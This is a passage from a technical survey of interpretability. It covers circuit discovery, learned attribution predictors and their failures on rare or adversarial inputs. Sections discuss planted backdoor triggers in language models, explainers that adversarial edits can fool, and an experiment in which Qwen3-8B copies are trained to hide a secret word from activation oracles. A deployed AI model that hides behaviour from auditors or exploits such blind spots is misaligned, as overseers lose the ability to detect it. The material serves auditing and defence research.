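Whether one circuit can serve many inputs depends first on the size of the components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* extracts a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in each of six tasks, keeping the 10% of units that a gradient method ranks highest. It then defines a task's circuit as the units that appear in the circuits of at least half of its prompts. The task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit when the units were attention heads and MLP blocks (whole layers of neurons), but 3.9% when they were single neurons.

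The first figure overstates how good the constant is. Most of the shared components were MLP blocks that ranked high for every task, related or not. Ablating another task's circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points less than ablating the task's own. A constant that lists these blocks is right for nearly every prompt, but an auditor learns little from it about any particular prompt. The overlap also measures only which components are listed, so it would stay the same even if their scores varied a great deal between prompts.

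The second figure probably exaggerates how much neurons' roles vary, because some of the disagreement between prompts must come from the attribution methods. Single-prompt gradient scores are noisy, and even for heads and blocks, two methods applied to the same prompt had a rank correlation of only 0.36.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, question the assumption that one circuit serves a whole task. They first deliberately mixed two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. The table gives the faithfulness of circuits containing the top 5% of edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model's performance.

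| Circuit found on | Tested on addition | Tested on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture works for both tasks because it contains parts of both circuits. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit, and 15% were only in the addition circuit. If it were used as an attribution for an addition prompt, most of its edges would be ones that addition doesn't appear to need, and this wouldn't be apparent from its high faithfulness.

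Rai and colleagues then varied prompts within four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the Mary-and-John sentence or asking about a different box. They tested 136 pairs of variants in three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. In one case with a large loss, Qwen2.5-7B's circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Some of the other failures may involve only small losses, because Rai and colleagues count any loss larger than the sampling noise as a failure.

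*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives evidence for the opposite view. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. The models had to copy a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt, and each prompt used words from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five models with *ACDC*, a widely used search method. ACDC patches the network's edges one at a time and permanently removes an edge if patching it changes the output by less than a threshold. Each removal affects the later tests, so when two edges can replace each other, tiny differences can decide which one ACDC keeps.

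The differences between circuits from different bands were little evidence of specialisation, because circuits from different samples of the same band differed almost as much. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37 (the number of shared edges divided by the number in either circuit), and circuits from different samples of the same band overlapped by 0.39. Edges found for just one band improved performance on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on that band. In every model except the smallest, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

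To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on the first word of the prompt. Ablations confirmed that the rules used different components. This time, the edges found for one rule did not help with the other, and overlap was 0.79 within a rule but 0.21 between rules. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave results like those for copying.

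The two papers are mostly compatible. Word frequency doesn't change what the model has to do to copy a word, whereas a third person or a different box may. Rai and colleagues also tested whether circuits work on other variants, as Makou and colleagues recommend, instead of relying on overlap. One-way transfer is harder to interpret, because it also appeared in the copying task. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, while circuits for common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rarer words being larger. Rai and colleagues' circuits were all the same size, so this can't explain their results. A harder variant might still use everything that an easier one uses and more.

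Rai and colleagues' results suggest that a per-input predictor has something to learn, at least when prompts differ in structure, but Makou and colleagues' results suggest that much of the difference between individual circuits isn't worth learning. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) goes further and finds several circuits with little overlap that each support the same task in the same model. A predictor trained to reproduce ACDC's output would have to learn arbitrary choices between these circuits. Regression scores such as COAR's are a safer target because, with independent ablations and enough runs, they have a single best value for each input.

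### Between one answer and a new one each time

If prompts fall into a few groups, an auditor could store one circuit per group. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for single Mary-and-John prompts form clusters. In GPT-2 the clusters depend strongly on the order in which the two people appear, and in Pythia they depend more on the wording. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their attribution scores, then extracting a circuit for each group. They tested this on pairs of prompt variants. In seven pairs, neither variant's circuit had worked on the other variant, and the clustering separated the variants in all seven. In four of those seven, the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants. On the other pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than splitting the prompts at random. They leave open how to assign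 a new prompt to a group, which a predictor would have to do.

Wu and Barez avoid the assignment problem by trying several circuits and measuring which one works best. For each question, they compute edge scores on the original and on nine paraphrases, build ten circuits, run all ten on the original question, and keep the one whose output is closest to the full model's. On multiple-choice exam questions, circuits with 1.3% of the edges of a small Llama model reached an average faithfulness of 0.6. Circuits built from the original question's scores alone needed about 52% of the edges to do as well, and averaging the scores over all ten versions did no better. So averaging isn't always the best way to reuse information from similar inputs. Choosing the circuit by the same measure they report must inflate the result somewhat, since one of the ten may match the output by luck.

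For the Mary-and-John task, the "paraphrases" were nine other prompts from the dataset. An auditor could store circuits for such prompts in advance and test each one on a new input with a single forward pass. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) makes a similar proposal for editing facts in language models. It finds that circuits for 200 facts in GPT-2 Large overlap much more than random sets of the same size, and suggests using stored circuits as starting points and refining them for each fact.

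### Learning the search instead of the answer

Stored circuits help only if the new behaviour resembles an old one. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) tries to reuse the search instead. He trained a policy, a network that chooses what to do next, to prune the connections of GPT-2 small until only a circuit remains. The training covered twelve behaviours, four variants each of three tasks: the Mary-and-John task, completing a range of years with a later year, and filling in the documentation of a Python function. He then froze the policy and applied it to seven other behaviours.

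GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, too many for the policy to handle, so a prefilter scores them all with integrated gradients and keeps the top 3,000. The prefilter therefore does part of the selection, and the policy can only choose from the edges it keeps. Khadka had to leave out induction, a well-known behaviour in which the model continues a repeated sequence, because a faithful circuit for it needed about 16,000 candidate edges.

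At each step, the *state* that the policy reads contains

- the gradient score, rank, layers and component types of every candidate edge;
- similar information about every component;
- a record of which edges remain;
- six overall figures, such as the current faithfulness and how far it is above the target.

The possible *actions* are to stop, to cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, or to cut all of one component's remaining outgoing edges. Cuts are permanent. After every cut, GPT-2 runs once with the removed edges patched to measure the new faithfulness, f = 1 − D/D₀, where D is the divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, and D₀ is that divergence when every edge is cut.

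The *reward* for a step is the change in

Φ = (1 − k/3000) − 5 × max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of edges left and τ is the target, set to the faithfulness of all 3,000 candidates together. Cutting 30 edges without falling below the target earns 0.01. Letting faithfulness fall 0.01 below the target costs 0.05, as much as cutting 150 edges earns. The policy applies the same small network to every edge, so it can work on a behaviour with a different set of candidates.

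The table compares three ways of finding a circuit for five of the seven new behaviours. The retrained policy had 80 further rounds of training on the new behaviour. For ACDC, Khadka tried three thresholds and took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.9. Each entry gives the number of edges, with faithfulness in brackets.

| New behaviour | Frozen policy | Retrained policy | ACDC |
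|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronoun | 628 (0.997) | 390 (0.995) | 67 (0.94) |
| Simple syllogism | 1,175 (0.826) | 290 (0.920) | 108 (0.93) |
| Opposite syllogism | 779 (0.847) | 700 (0.943) | 155 (0.92) |
| Country and capital | 753 (0.843) | 650 (0.892) | 113 (0.72) |
| Multiple choice | 819 (0.874) | 700 (0.933) | 217 (0.94) |

The frozen policy's circuits are several times larger than ACDC's, and four of the five have faithfulness below 0.9. Retraining raises faithfulness in those four cases, but it makes the circuit much smaller only for the simple syllogism, where the model has to determine whether a statement is true. ACDC does clearly worse on one behaviour, naming a country's capital, where no threshold gives a circuit with faithfulness of at least 0.9.

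The policy did learn something general. Khadka trained new policies from scratch on each of the seven behaviours for 200 rounds, two and a half times as long as the retraining. The circuits from these new policies were still 1.3 to 3.3 times as large as those from the retrained policy, and usually had similar or lower faithfulness.

The policy also improved on the gradient scores it received. On nine of ten behaviours (the seven new ones and one from each training family), its circuit was at least as faithful as a circuit made of the same number of top-scoring edges. Between 30% and 50% of the edges it kept were not among those top-scoring edges, and deleting them lowered faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours. This supports the idea that a predictor should take gradient scores as input and learn to correct them. But the policy also measures the real effect of every cut, so the experiment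 doesn't show how much it could correct from the scores alone.

### What the learned search costs

Unlike a predictor such as AT2, the frozen policy needs many runs of the model for every new behaviour. It makes 17 attempts of about 150 steps each, which takes about 2,500 forward passes, and keeps the most faithful circuit. Training the policy took about 600,000 passes, and each retraining takes another 40,000. ACDC needed between 3,400 and 19,940 passes per behaviour, averaging about 8,300 over the ten that Khadka compared.

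By the break-even formula, the frozen policy starts to save computation after

n\* = 600,000 / (8,300 − 2,500) ≈ 100 behaviours

The break-even point depends heavily on which behaviours come up. It is about 34 if they are all as difficult for ACDC as the Python task, and about 670 if they are all as easy as completing acronyms. For the seven new behaviours alone, ACDC averaged about 6,600 passes, which gives a break-even point of around 145. The comparison also favours the policy, because the policy's circuits are larger and often less faithful than ACDC's.

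If the policy is retrained for each new behaviour, it never saves compute over ACDC, because each behaviour takes about 42,500 passes, more than twice the most ACDC needed. Khadka acknowledges this and claims only that a search procedure can be learned and reused, not that it reduces total compute.

Keeping only the edges with the highest gradient scores takes almost no further computation. On the year, pronoun and acronym tasks, this gave faithful circuits of about 100 edges, far smaller than the policy's. But on the syllogisms and on country and capital, it needed most of the 3,000 candidate edges or never reached 0.9. A learned search would be most useful for behaviours like these, where many edges each contribute a little.

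MechRL amortizes over behaviours, not over single inputs. Khadka defined each behaviour with twenty pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, and the policy returns one circuit for all of them. That circuit is a constant predictor, so like any average, it can be wrong for individual prompts if the model uses different mechanisms for them. Khadka didn't test the policy on single unfamiliar inputs, which would require a suitable corrupted version of each input and a measure of success for ranking the edges.

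For future work, he suggests training a model to predict how a cut will change faithfulness, so that the policy could plan over all 32,000 edges without running GPT-2 at every step. Such a model would be closer to an attribution predictor.

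## Rare inputs and the limits of a low average error

A single stored circuit is wrong for inputs that the model processes in an unusual way. A trained predictor can fail on the same inputs, and if they are rare enough, these failures barely raise its average error. Covert and colleagues minimise a loss, L_reg, that averages the squared error over the distribution of inputs, so rare kinds of input have little influence on training.

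Suppose that the average error is e and that a group of inputs makes up a fraction p of the total. Errors on the other inputs can't be negative, so p times the group's mean error is at most e, which gives

mean error in the group ≤ e/p

If a predictor's average error is e, its average error on a group that makes up a fraction p of inputs can be as high as e/p. This happens when the predictor is exactly right about every input outside the group. For a group that makes up one input in 1,000, the error can be a thousand times the overall average.

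### A trigger in one input out of 1,000

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that someone trained into a model, and its *trigger* is the rare input feature that switches it on. Suppose the three-component network used earlier to define the amortization gap has its reference scores of (2, 1, 0) only on ordinary inputs. One input in 1,000 contains a trigger that makes the third component alone determine the output, and the reference scores on those inputs are (0, 0, 5).

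A predictor that can't distinguish triggered inputs from ordinary ones has to give both the same scores. The scores with the lowest average squared error are the mean:

0.999 × (2, 1, 0) + 0.001 × (0, 0, 5) = (1.998, 0.999, 0.005)

The last row of the table assumes that the components don't interact and that each run ablates them independently.

| | Ordinary inputs | Triggered inputs | Average over all inputs |
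|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the predictor | 0.00003 | 29.9 | 0.03 |
| Squared size of the reference scores | 5 | 25 | 5.02 |
| Correlation of predicted and actual margins | 1.000 | 0.002 | 0.999 |

The average error is only 0.6% of the average squared size of the scores. But on triggered inputs, the predictor gives the lowest rank to the only component that matters, and its error is larger than 25, the error from predicting zero for every component. The correlation that Shah and colleagues average over pictures would not reveal the problem either.

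A low enough average error would rule this out. To guarantee an error of at most 2.5 on triggered inputs, which is a tenth of the squared size of their scores, the average error could be no more than 0.0025, or 0.05% of the average squared size. A predictor whose margins had a correlation of 0.99 with those from the reference scores would still leave about 2% of the variance unexplained, forty times that limit. If the trigger appeared in one input out of a million, the average error would have to be a thousand times lower still.

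The bound is a worst case. Pictures of a rare breed of dog are also rare inputs, but if the network processes them with the same filters it uses for other dogs, the predictor will probably be accurate on them. The large errors come from inputs that are both rare and processed differently from common ones, as triggered inputs are.

### Invisible triggers and unseen triggers

The predictor in the example may fail because the trigger does not affect the information the predictor receives. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes an extreme case, a predictor of feature scores for tabular data that never runs the model it explains. It uses only the distribution of the inputs, and its scores are meant to be "true to the data" rather than "true to the model". A clean model and a copy with a backdoor would therefore get the same scores, however much data the predictor had trained on. A predictor that reads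 the network's activations is more likely to detect the trigger, because a trigger that changes the output must also change some activations. But it may still miss the trigger if it reads only a few layers.

Alternatively, the trigger may show clearly in the activations but never have occurred in training. AT2 and the visual predictor of Kang and colleagues each used 2,000 training examples. If a trigger appears in one input out of 1,000, the probability that a random sample of that size contains no case of it is 0.999^2000, or 13.5%. If it appears in one input out of a million, the probability is 99.8%.

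On average, a sample of 2,000 contains two cases of the more common trigger, which may be too few to learn from. Noise in the labels averages out only over inputs that the predictor treats alike. With labels from 1,000 runs per picture on the ImageNet ResNet-50, averaging over two triggered pictures would still leave more than 11 times as much noise as signal.

Training also takes longer to fit rare inputs. A parameter that matters only on triggered inputs gets a useful gradient from one input in 1,000, so it changes very slowly with plain gradient descent. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same effect in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. It proves that rare and common features have the same local learning rate when updates are rescaled using a measure of how much each parameter changes the model's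 probability distribution. On synthetic data, this method found rare features with few misses or false alarms and needed fewer training samples than versions without the rescaling.

Rescaling can't help when there are almost no examples. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that a sparse autoencoder learned no feature for purple underparts in a collection of bird photographs, because very few of the birds had them.

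### COAR and a known backdoor

COAR can respond to a trigger once an auditor has an input that contains one. Shah and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18. They added a small blue square to the corner of half the airplane pictures in the CIFAR-10 training set, and the network learned to associate the square with airplanes. Its accuracy was 89% on ordinary test pictures and 37% on the same pictures with the square added.

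They then took ten pictures, each with and without the square, and computed COAR scores for all twenty. For each filter i, they calculated

τ_i = (mean score with the square − mean score without it) / √(σ²_with/10 + σ²_without/10)

where σ² is the variance of the filter's scores over the ten pictures. This is the statistic of a two-sample t-test. A strongly negative value means that the filter does much more to harm the right answer, or much less to support it, when the square is present.

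Ablating the 25 filters with the most negative values, about 1% of the total, raised accuracy on triggered pictures from 37% to 84%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by at most 1 percentage point. The correlation between the network's outputs on the two versions of a picture rose from 0.41 to 0.92, so the square had lost most of its influence. If each attribution took the usual 50,000 forward passes, the whole search needed about a million.

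A predictor that had never learned about the square might well fail at this task. If it ignored the square, it would give both versions of each picture the same scores, so τ would be zero for every filter.

But Shah and colleagues already had the trigger and could make as many pairs as they wanted, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor can't do. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes a method for language models that also requires knowledge of the backdoor. It scores each attention head by how much ablating it affects the backdoor's target output on average, so someone has to know that output in advance. The blue square also wasn't rare. It appeared in 5% of the training pictures, and at that frequency e/p is only 20 times the average error.

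The same editing procedure works for rare groups that occur naturally in the data. A ResNet-50 trained to recognise blond hair in pictures of celebrities correctly classified only 47% of blond men, who were uncommon in its training data. Shah and colleagues used attributions for 20 pictures of blond men and 20 other pictures to find 26 filters whose removal raised that accuracy to 85%, though overall accuracy fell by 5%. A few per-input attributions can therefore be very useful once an auditor knows which group to examine.

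### Giving rare inputs more weight

An auditor who knows the group can also include more of it in the predictor's training set. Whether this works depends on whether the predictor can recognise the group. In the three-component example, suppose that oversampling raises the share of triggered inputs from 0.001 to a. If the predictor still can't see the trigger, it outputs

(1 − a) × (2, 1, 0) + a × (0, 0, 5)

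with a squared error of 30a² on ordinary inputs and 30(1 − a)² on triggered ones. With equal shares, the output is (1, 0.5, 2.5) and the error is 7.5 on both. The triggered inputs have improved, but the average error in actual use has risen from 0.03 to 7.5, and the predictor now ranks a useless component first on ordinary inputs.

*Worst-group training* minimises the error of whichever group has the largest error, instead of the average over all inputs. In this example it gives the same (1, 0.5, 2.5), because any other mixture increases the error for one group. If the predictor can detect the trigger and has enough capacity, this conflict disappears, and either method can train it to predict both sets of scores. Li and colleagues used a form of oversampling when they split their patches evenly between those that changed the answer and those that didn't. They could do this because they had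 run the patches and so knew which group each one belonged to.

Evidence from simpler explanation methods is mixed. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how often explanation models agree with the classifiers they imitate, for different demographic groups in four tabular datasets. One classifier was a neural network that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam. LIME's explanations agreed with it 21 percentage points less often for the racial group with the lowest agreement, out of five, than on average.

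Balagopalan and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the differences between groups. The first, *Just Train Twice*, fits a model, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and fits a second model with more weight on those examples. This reduced the differences for LIME's explanations of neural networks on three of the four datasets, but differences of 1 to 2 points could remain. The second was to oversample minority groups when training a decision tree to imitate the classifier. This didn't help on most datasets, and in one case it made the difference substantially larger.

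The decision tree is the closer analogy to an attribution predictor because a single tree has to serve every input. It also has little capacity, so improving its explanations for one group may worsen them for another, as with the invisible trigger. The group with the worst explanations wasn't always the smallest, so oversampling by size alone may help the wrong group.

Just Train Twice needs no group labels, so it would suit an auditor who doesn't know what the rare groups are. But it can only give more weight to inputs already in the training set. For an attribution predictor, it would also need reference attributions accurate enough to show which predictions were wrong.

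Recent work on subgroups mostly examines per-input methods. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a study of healthcare predictions in which SHAP and LIME were less faithful and less stable for minority patients, partly because the training data contained fewer of them. No published study appears to break down a learned attribution predictor's error by subgroup.

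### How much triggered text is enough?

The closest measurement of the effect of rarity comes from work on sparse autoencoders. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors for research. A three-word trigger makes the models continue an English prompt in French, and another makes them continue in German.

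Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders on the activations of the 8-billion-parameter model, using text with different proportions of triggered examples. They looked for the feature that best separated triggered prompts from translation requests and ordinary text. The table gives the best F1 score (1 is perfect) for each proportion, using their default type of autoencoder.

| Triggered text in training | French trigger, layer 15 | German trigger, layer 15 | French trigger, layer 26 |
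|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| About 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| About 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

At layer 15, about halfway through the model, some autoencoders had a good detector for the trigger without seeing it in training. At layer 26, good detectors appeared only when 1% of the training text was triggered. Even then, the median F1 for the French trigger was 0.13, so most of the autoencoders still lacked a good detector. An auditor who didn't know the trigger couldn't pick out the few good ones, because calculating F1 requires triggered prompts.

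The autoencoders trained without triggered text approximate a blind audit, in which the auditor suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger. Some of their features controlled the output language. At layer 15, strengthening one feature made 91% of clean prompts continue in French, and strengthening another made 93% continue in German.

But these autoencoders lost most of the trigger's own effect. When Antoun and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time, and the German trigger never worked. With autoencoders trained on 1% triggered text, the rates at the same layer were as high as 82% and 92%. Antoun and colleagues conclude that tracing how a trigger produces its behaviour still requires comparisons with triggered text.

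These results concern learned features, not component scores, and an attribution predictor must do more than recognise a trigger. One attention feature at layer 15 detected the French trigger perfectly, yet ablating the features selected from that autoencoder did nothing to prevent the switch to French. A predictor could detect the trigger and still give high scores to components that respond to it without causing the output. It needs labels from ablations on triggered inputs to learn which components matter.

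### Generalising from shared components

A predictor might score components correctly on an input with an unseen trigger if the backdoor uses components that also matter on ordinary inputs. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) finds that Gaperon's triggers use the model's normal language components. A predictor trained on ordinary French text would have examples of those components in use. If it takes their activations as input, it might give them high scores when a trigger activates them.

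Different backdoors also seem to share components. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that they run through common pathways in the model's parameters, and that ablating single attention heads in critical layers lowers the attack success rate by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger. An auditor could therefore plant several backdoors and train a predictor on them, hoping it would generalise to an unknown one. But planting them changes the network, so the predictor would learn the changed network's scores.

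The extent to which triggers share features varies. Antoun and colleagues found features that detected both the French and the German trigger in 13 of 27 layers of the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, but found none in 10 layers of the 1-billion-parameter model. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also looks for a mechanism common to many backdoors, but notes that triggers that vary or depend on general features of the text remain hard to detect.

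Sharing also has a disadvantage. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* warns that methods that look for abnormal activations may miss a backdoor that uses the model's normal components. So when a predictor does get a triggered input wrong, the activations may look too ordinary to signal a problem.

Tests of learned explainers on unfamiliar inputs are fairly encouraging. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models on a variety of tasks to answer questions about another model's activations. These oracles generalised to new kinds of input and did at least as well as the best existing methods on auditing benchmarks. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) tested an amortized image explainer, trained on ImageNet, on ten other datasets without further training. On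 average, it agreed with the reference explanations better than a model not trained to explain, but less well than the paper's own method. Both results are averages over fairly ordinary inputs, so neither rules out large errors on a rare group of inputs.

Per-input methods can also get worse on unfamiliar inputs, so amortization isn't always the cause. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes one that selects the important regions of a picture. On a familiar dataset of bird pictures, it selected coherent parts of the bird, but on a related dataset with other species, it selected fragments and irrelevant background. Other per-input methods may therefore not share COAR's accuracy on corrupted pictures.

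Including a hidden behaviour in the training data can even make a learned explainer worse at reporting it. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word, such as "leaf", without saying it. They then trained oracles on the activations of different copies and asked the oracles for the word. The table gives results for copies trained only on this game that learned to cooperate by giving hints.

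| Oracle trained on activations from | Secret word named exactly |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% |

The oracles that failed still had the information. A simple classifier could usually identify the secret word from their internal states, and undoing an oracle's training in a few middle layers made the word more likely to appear in its answers. All the oracles did worse, and differed less from one another, with copies that had learned to refuse questions about the secret.

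A likely explanation is that the secret word left a trace in the training activations whatever the text was about, but every oracle was trained on the same questions, none of which required naming the word, so it could learn to ignore the trace. An attribution predictor should be less prone to this if its training labels come from ablations on triggered inputs, because a trigger that changes which components matter also changes the labels.

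## Inputs chosen to make the prediction fail

The e/p bound limits a predictor's mean error on rare inputs, but it doesn't protect against an *adversarial* input, which an attacker chooses because it makes the prediction fail. Ordinary use might never produce that input, so p can be arbitrarily close to zero, which makes e/p arbitrarily large. Testing on more ordinary inputs doesn't help, because the attacker doesn't choose from them.

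PGExplainer, a trained explainer for graph neural networks, lost much more accuracy when changes to its input were chosen deliberately than when they were random. Graph neural networks classify the points in a graph, such as the users of a social network, partly by their connections. PGExplainer learns from many examples to score how much each connection contributes to a classification. It is therefore amortized, although it scores parts of the input instead of components. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (Li, Geisler and colleagues, 2024) tested it on artificial graphs with known correct explanations. On graphs of about 300 points, the connections it selected had an overlap of 0.641 with the correct ones, where 1 is perfect. Adding or removing 15 random connections left the overlap at 0.638. Changing about six connections chosen to make the explainer fail lowered it to 0.375,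 although the predicted class changed for only 0.2% of points.

The random changes altered the explainer's output more than the chosen changes did, with a cosine similarity to the original output of 0.945, against 0.975 for the chosen changes. A test that measured only how far the output moved would have rated the random changes as worse, although they were harmless. Some of the lost accuracy may reflect a change in the network itself. The chosen changes also shifted the network's confidence in its original answer by 0.14 on average, so it may have relied on different connections.

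A predictor could also fail if an attack on the model produces activations unlike any in the predictor's training data, or if developers train the model until its predicted scores look good.

### Attacks on the model itself

An input that makes a model misbehave, such as a prompt that gets around a language model's refusals, may also make the prediction fail, even if it wasn't designed to. It may cause the model to use components in combinations absent from the predictor's training data, as an unseen trigger would. For component scores, this argument has no direct evidence, and the evidence from related explainers is mixed.

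Attackers can fool a graph network by adding connections to its input graph. *Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations* (2021) found that PGExplainer could often mark the added connections as important, which would help an auditor. But an attack designed to fool both the network and the explainer kept those connections out of the explanation better than most alternatives did. The exception was adding connections at random, which easily avoided detection but did not reliably fool the network.

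The activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues also coped well with unfamiliar settings. However, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that current oracles hallucinate and give vague answers. It adds that oracles are hard to evaluate because they can reconstruct the input text from the activations and answer from that, a problem it calls "text-inversion confounds". Such an oracle would be little harder to deceive than someone who had only read the prompt. The paper's improved training method made the oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

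### Attacks that change only the predicted scores

An attacker might instead change the predictor's output without changing the model's computation. To demonstrate this for component scores, an experiment would have to show that the reference attribution stayed the same. The closest experiments check a weaker condition on sparse autoencoders, whose encoders are also trained predictors.

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) changed one token of a prompt and compared the most active features before and after. In the main test, on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, a well-chosen token left only 20% to 30% of the original features among the most active. Other tokens nearly doubled the overlap with the features of an unrelated prompt. Attacks on individual features succeeded for more than 60% of those selected,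 and for about 90% when the aim was to switch a feature off. They consistently failed to switch on the features that were initially least active, probably because many of those never activate on any input.

To check whether the attack had also changed how the model represented the prompts, Li, Srinivas and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's activations to recognise one broad property of each prompt, such as whether it was harmful. Across three models and four datasets, the classifiers missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often after the attack. So the model still represented the property, even though the autoencoder's description of the prompt had largely changed. This doesn't establish that the true attributions stayed the same, because the model can still represent a prompt as harmful while processing it differently in other ways.

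Even harmless edits change which features are active. When Li, Srinivas and colleagues replaced one word with a synonym, about 70% of the most active features remained, and none of the individual features they were tracking switched on or off. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) found larger changes in five families of language model. They tested sparse autoencoders and *transcoders*, which learn to reproduce the output of an MLP block through a small number of active features. They compared the 20 most active features before and after a change, and measured overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. In the worst layer of each model, the overlap was between 0.27 and 0.70 after one synonym and between 0.05 and 0.38 after a full paraphrase.

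The autoencoders don't account for all of that. GPT-2's next-word prediction changed for 21% of the one-word replacements, so a faithful description of its computation should sometimes have changed too, as Ladner and Althoff acknowledge.

Predictors that read attention weights, such as AT2, may also lack one source of robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) shows that ordinary training can make attributions more robust as a side effect, but proves that this benefit often fails to reach attention-based attributions, because models normalise attention weights to add up to 1. The result concerns attention-based attribution in general, and AT2's learned coefficients could reduce the problem or make it worse.

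### How much weakness the predictor adds

Attackers can mislead per-input methods too. The earliest attacks were on saliency maps, which use gradients to show which pixels mattered. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises how a nearly invisible change to a picture could transform the map but barely affect the prediction. Many image networks compute a function made of flat pieces joined at edges. The gradient is constant on each piece and jumps at the edges, so a tiny step across an edge can change the gradient a lot while hardly changing the output. Attribution patching also uses gradients, so it presumably shares some of this weakness.

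The fair measure of a predictor is therefore the extra weakness it adds:

(largest error an attacker can cause in the predictor's scores) − (largest error an attacker can cause in the per-input scores)

with the same limits on how far the input may change. Researchers would have to attack each method separately, because an input designed to fool the predictor will naturally look less harmful to a method it wasn't designed for. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) makes a related argument, that an attribution method's robustness should not depend on how robust the model is.

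Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, attacked PGExplainer and GNNExplainer, which optimises its scores separately for each input. The attacker couldn't delete any connection in the original explanation, and the network's predictions had to remain correct. The table gives the share of the original explanation's connections that dropped out, for a network of products and for graphs of molecules.

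| Explainer | Products, random changes | Products, chosen changes | Molecules, random changes | Molecules, chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer (per input) | 21.1% | 42.2% | 34.6% | 64.8% |
| PGExplainer (trained) | 7.7% | 36.1% | 44.7% | 64.8% |

The trained explainer appears to add no weakness here. On the product network, though, its stability under random changes is misleading, because the chosen changes altered PGExplainer's explanations nearly five times as much as the random ones did, compared with twice as much for GNNExplainer's. The table measures only how much the explanations changed, not whether they became less accurate. Li, Geisler and colleagues found that graphs altered to fool PGExplainer also fooled several per-input methods, including GNNExplainer, which suggests that part of the weakness lies in the networks or in what all these methods try to measure.

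### What robustness theory covers

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove a limit on how far an attacker can move the scores of per-input methods that remove input features and measure the effect. For Shapley values, Banzhaf values and leave-one-out,

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d × L × ‖x − x′‖

where φ is the list of scores, d is the number of features, and L is the fastest rate at which the model's output can change with its input. Each score is a weighted sum of model outputs for different sets of visible features, with positive weights that add up to 1 and negative weights that add up to −1. If no output can move by more than L × ‖x − x′‖, no score can move by more than twice that. The factor √d then turns a limit on each score into a limit on the length of the whole list.

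This version holds when each missing feature takes a fixed value or its value from another, randomly chosen input. If the replacements must fit the features that remain visible, L becomes L + 2BM, where B is the largest possible size of the model's output and M limits how quickly the range of plausible replacements can change with the visible features. For some data, no such M exists. The main theorem also assumes exact scores rather than estimates from a sample. Lin and colleagues call their bounds conservative because L describes the worst case over all possible inputs. In their experiments, penalising large weights during training, which tends to lower L, made Shapley values more stable.

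The theorem concerns input features, but a similar argument works for component scores if each run ablates components independently. Let δ be the most that the margin can move, in any ablated version of the network, when the input changes from x to x′. Then

‖w\*(x) − w\*(x′)‖ ≤ δ / √(q(1 − q))

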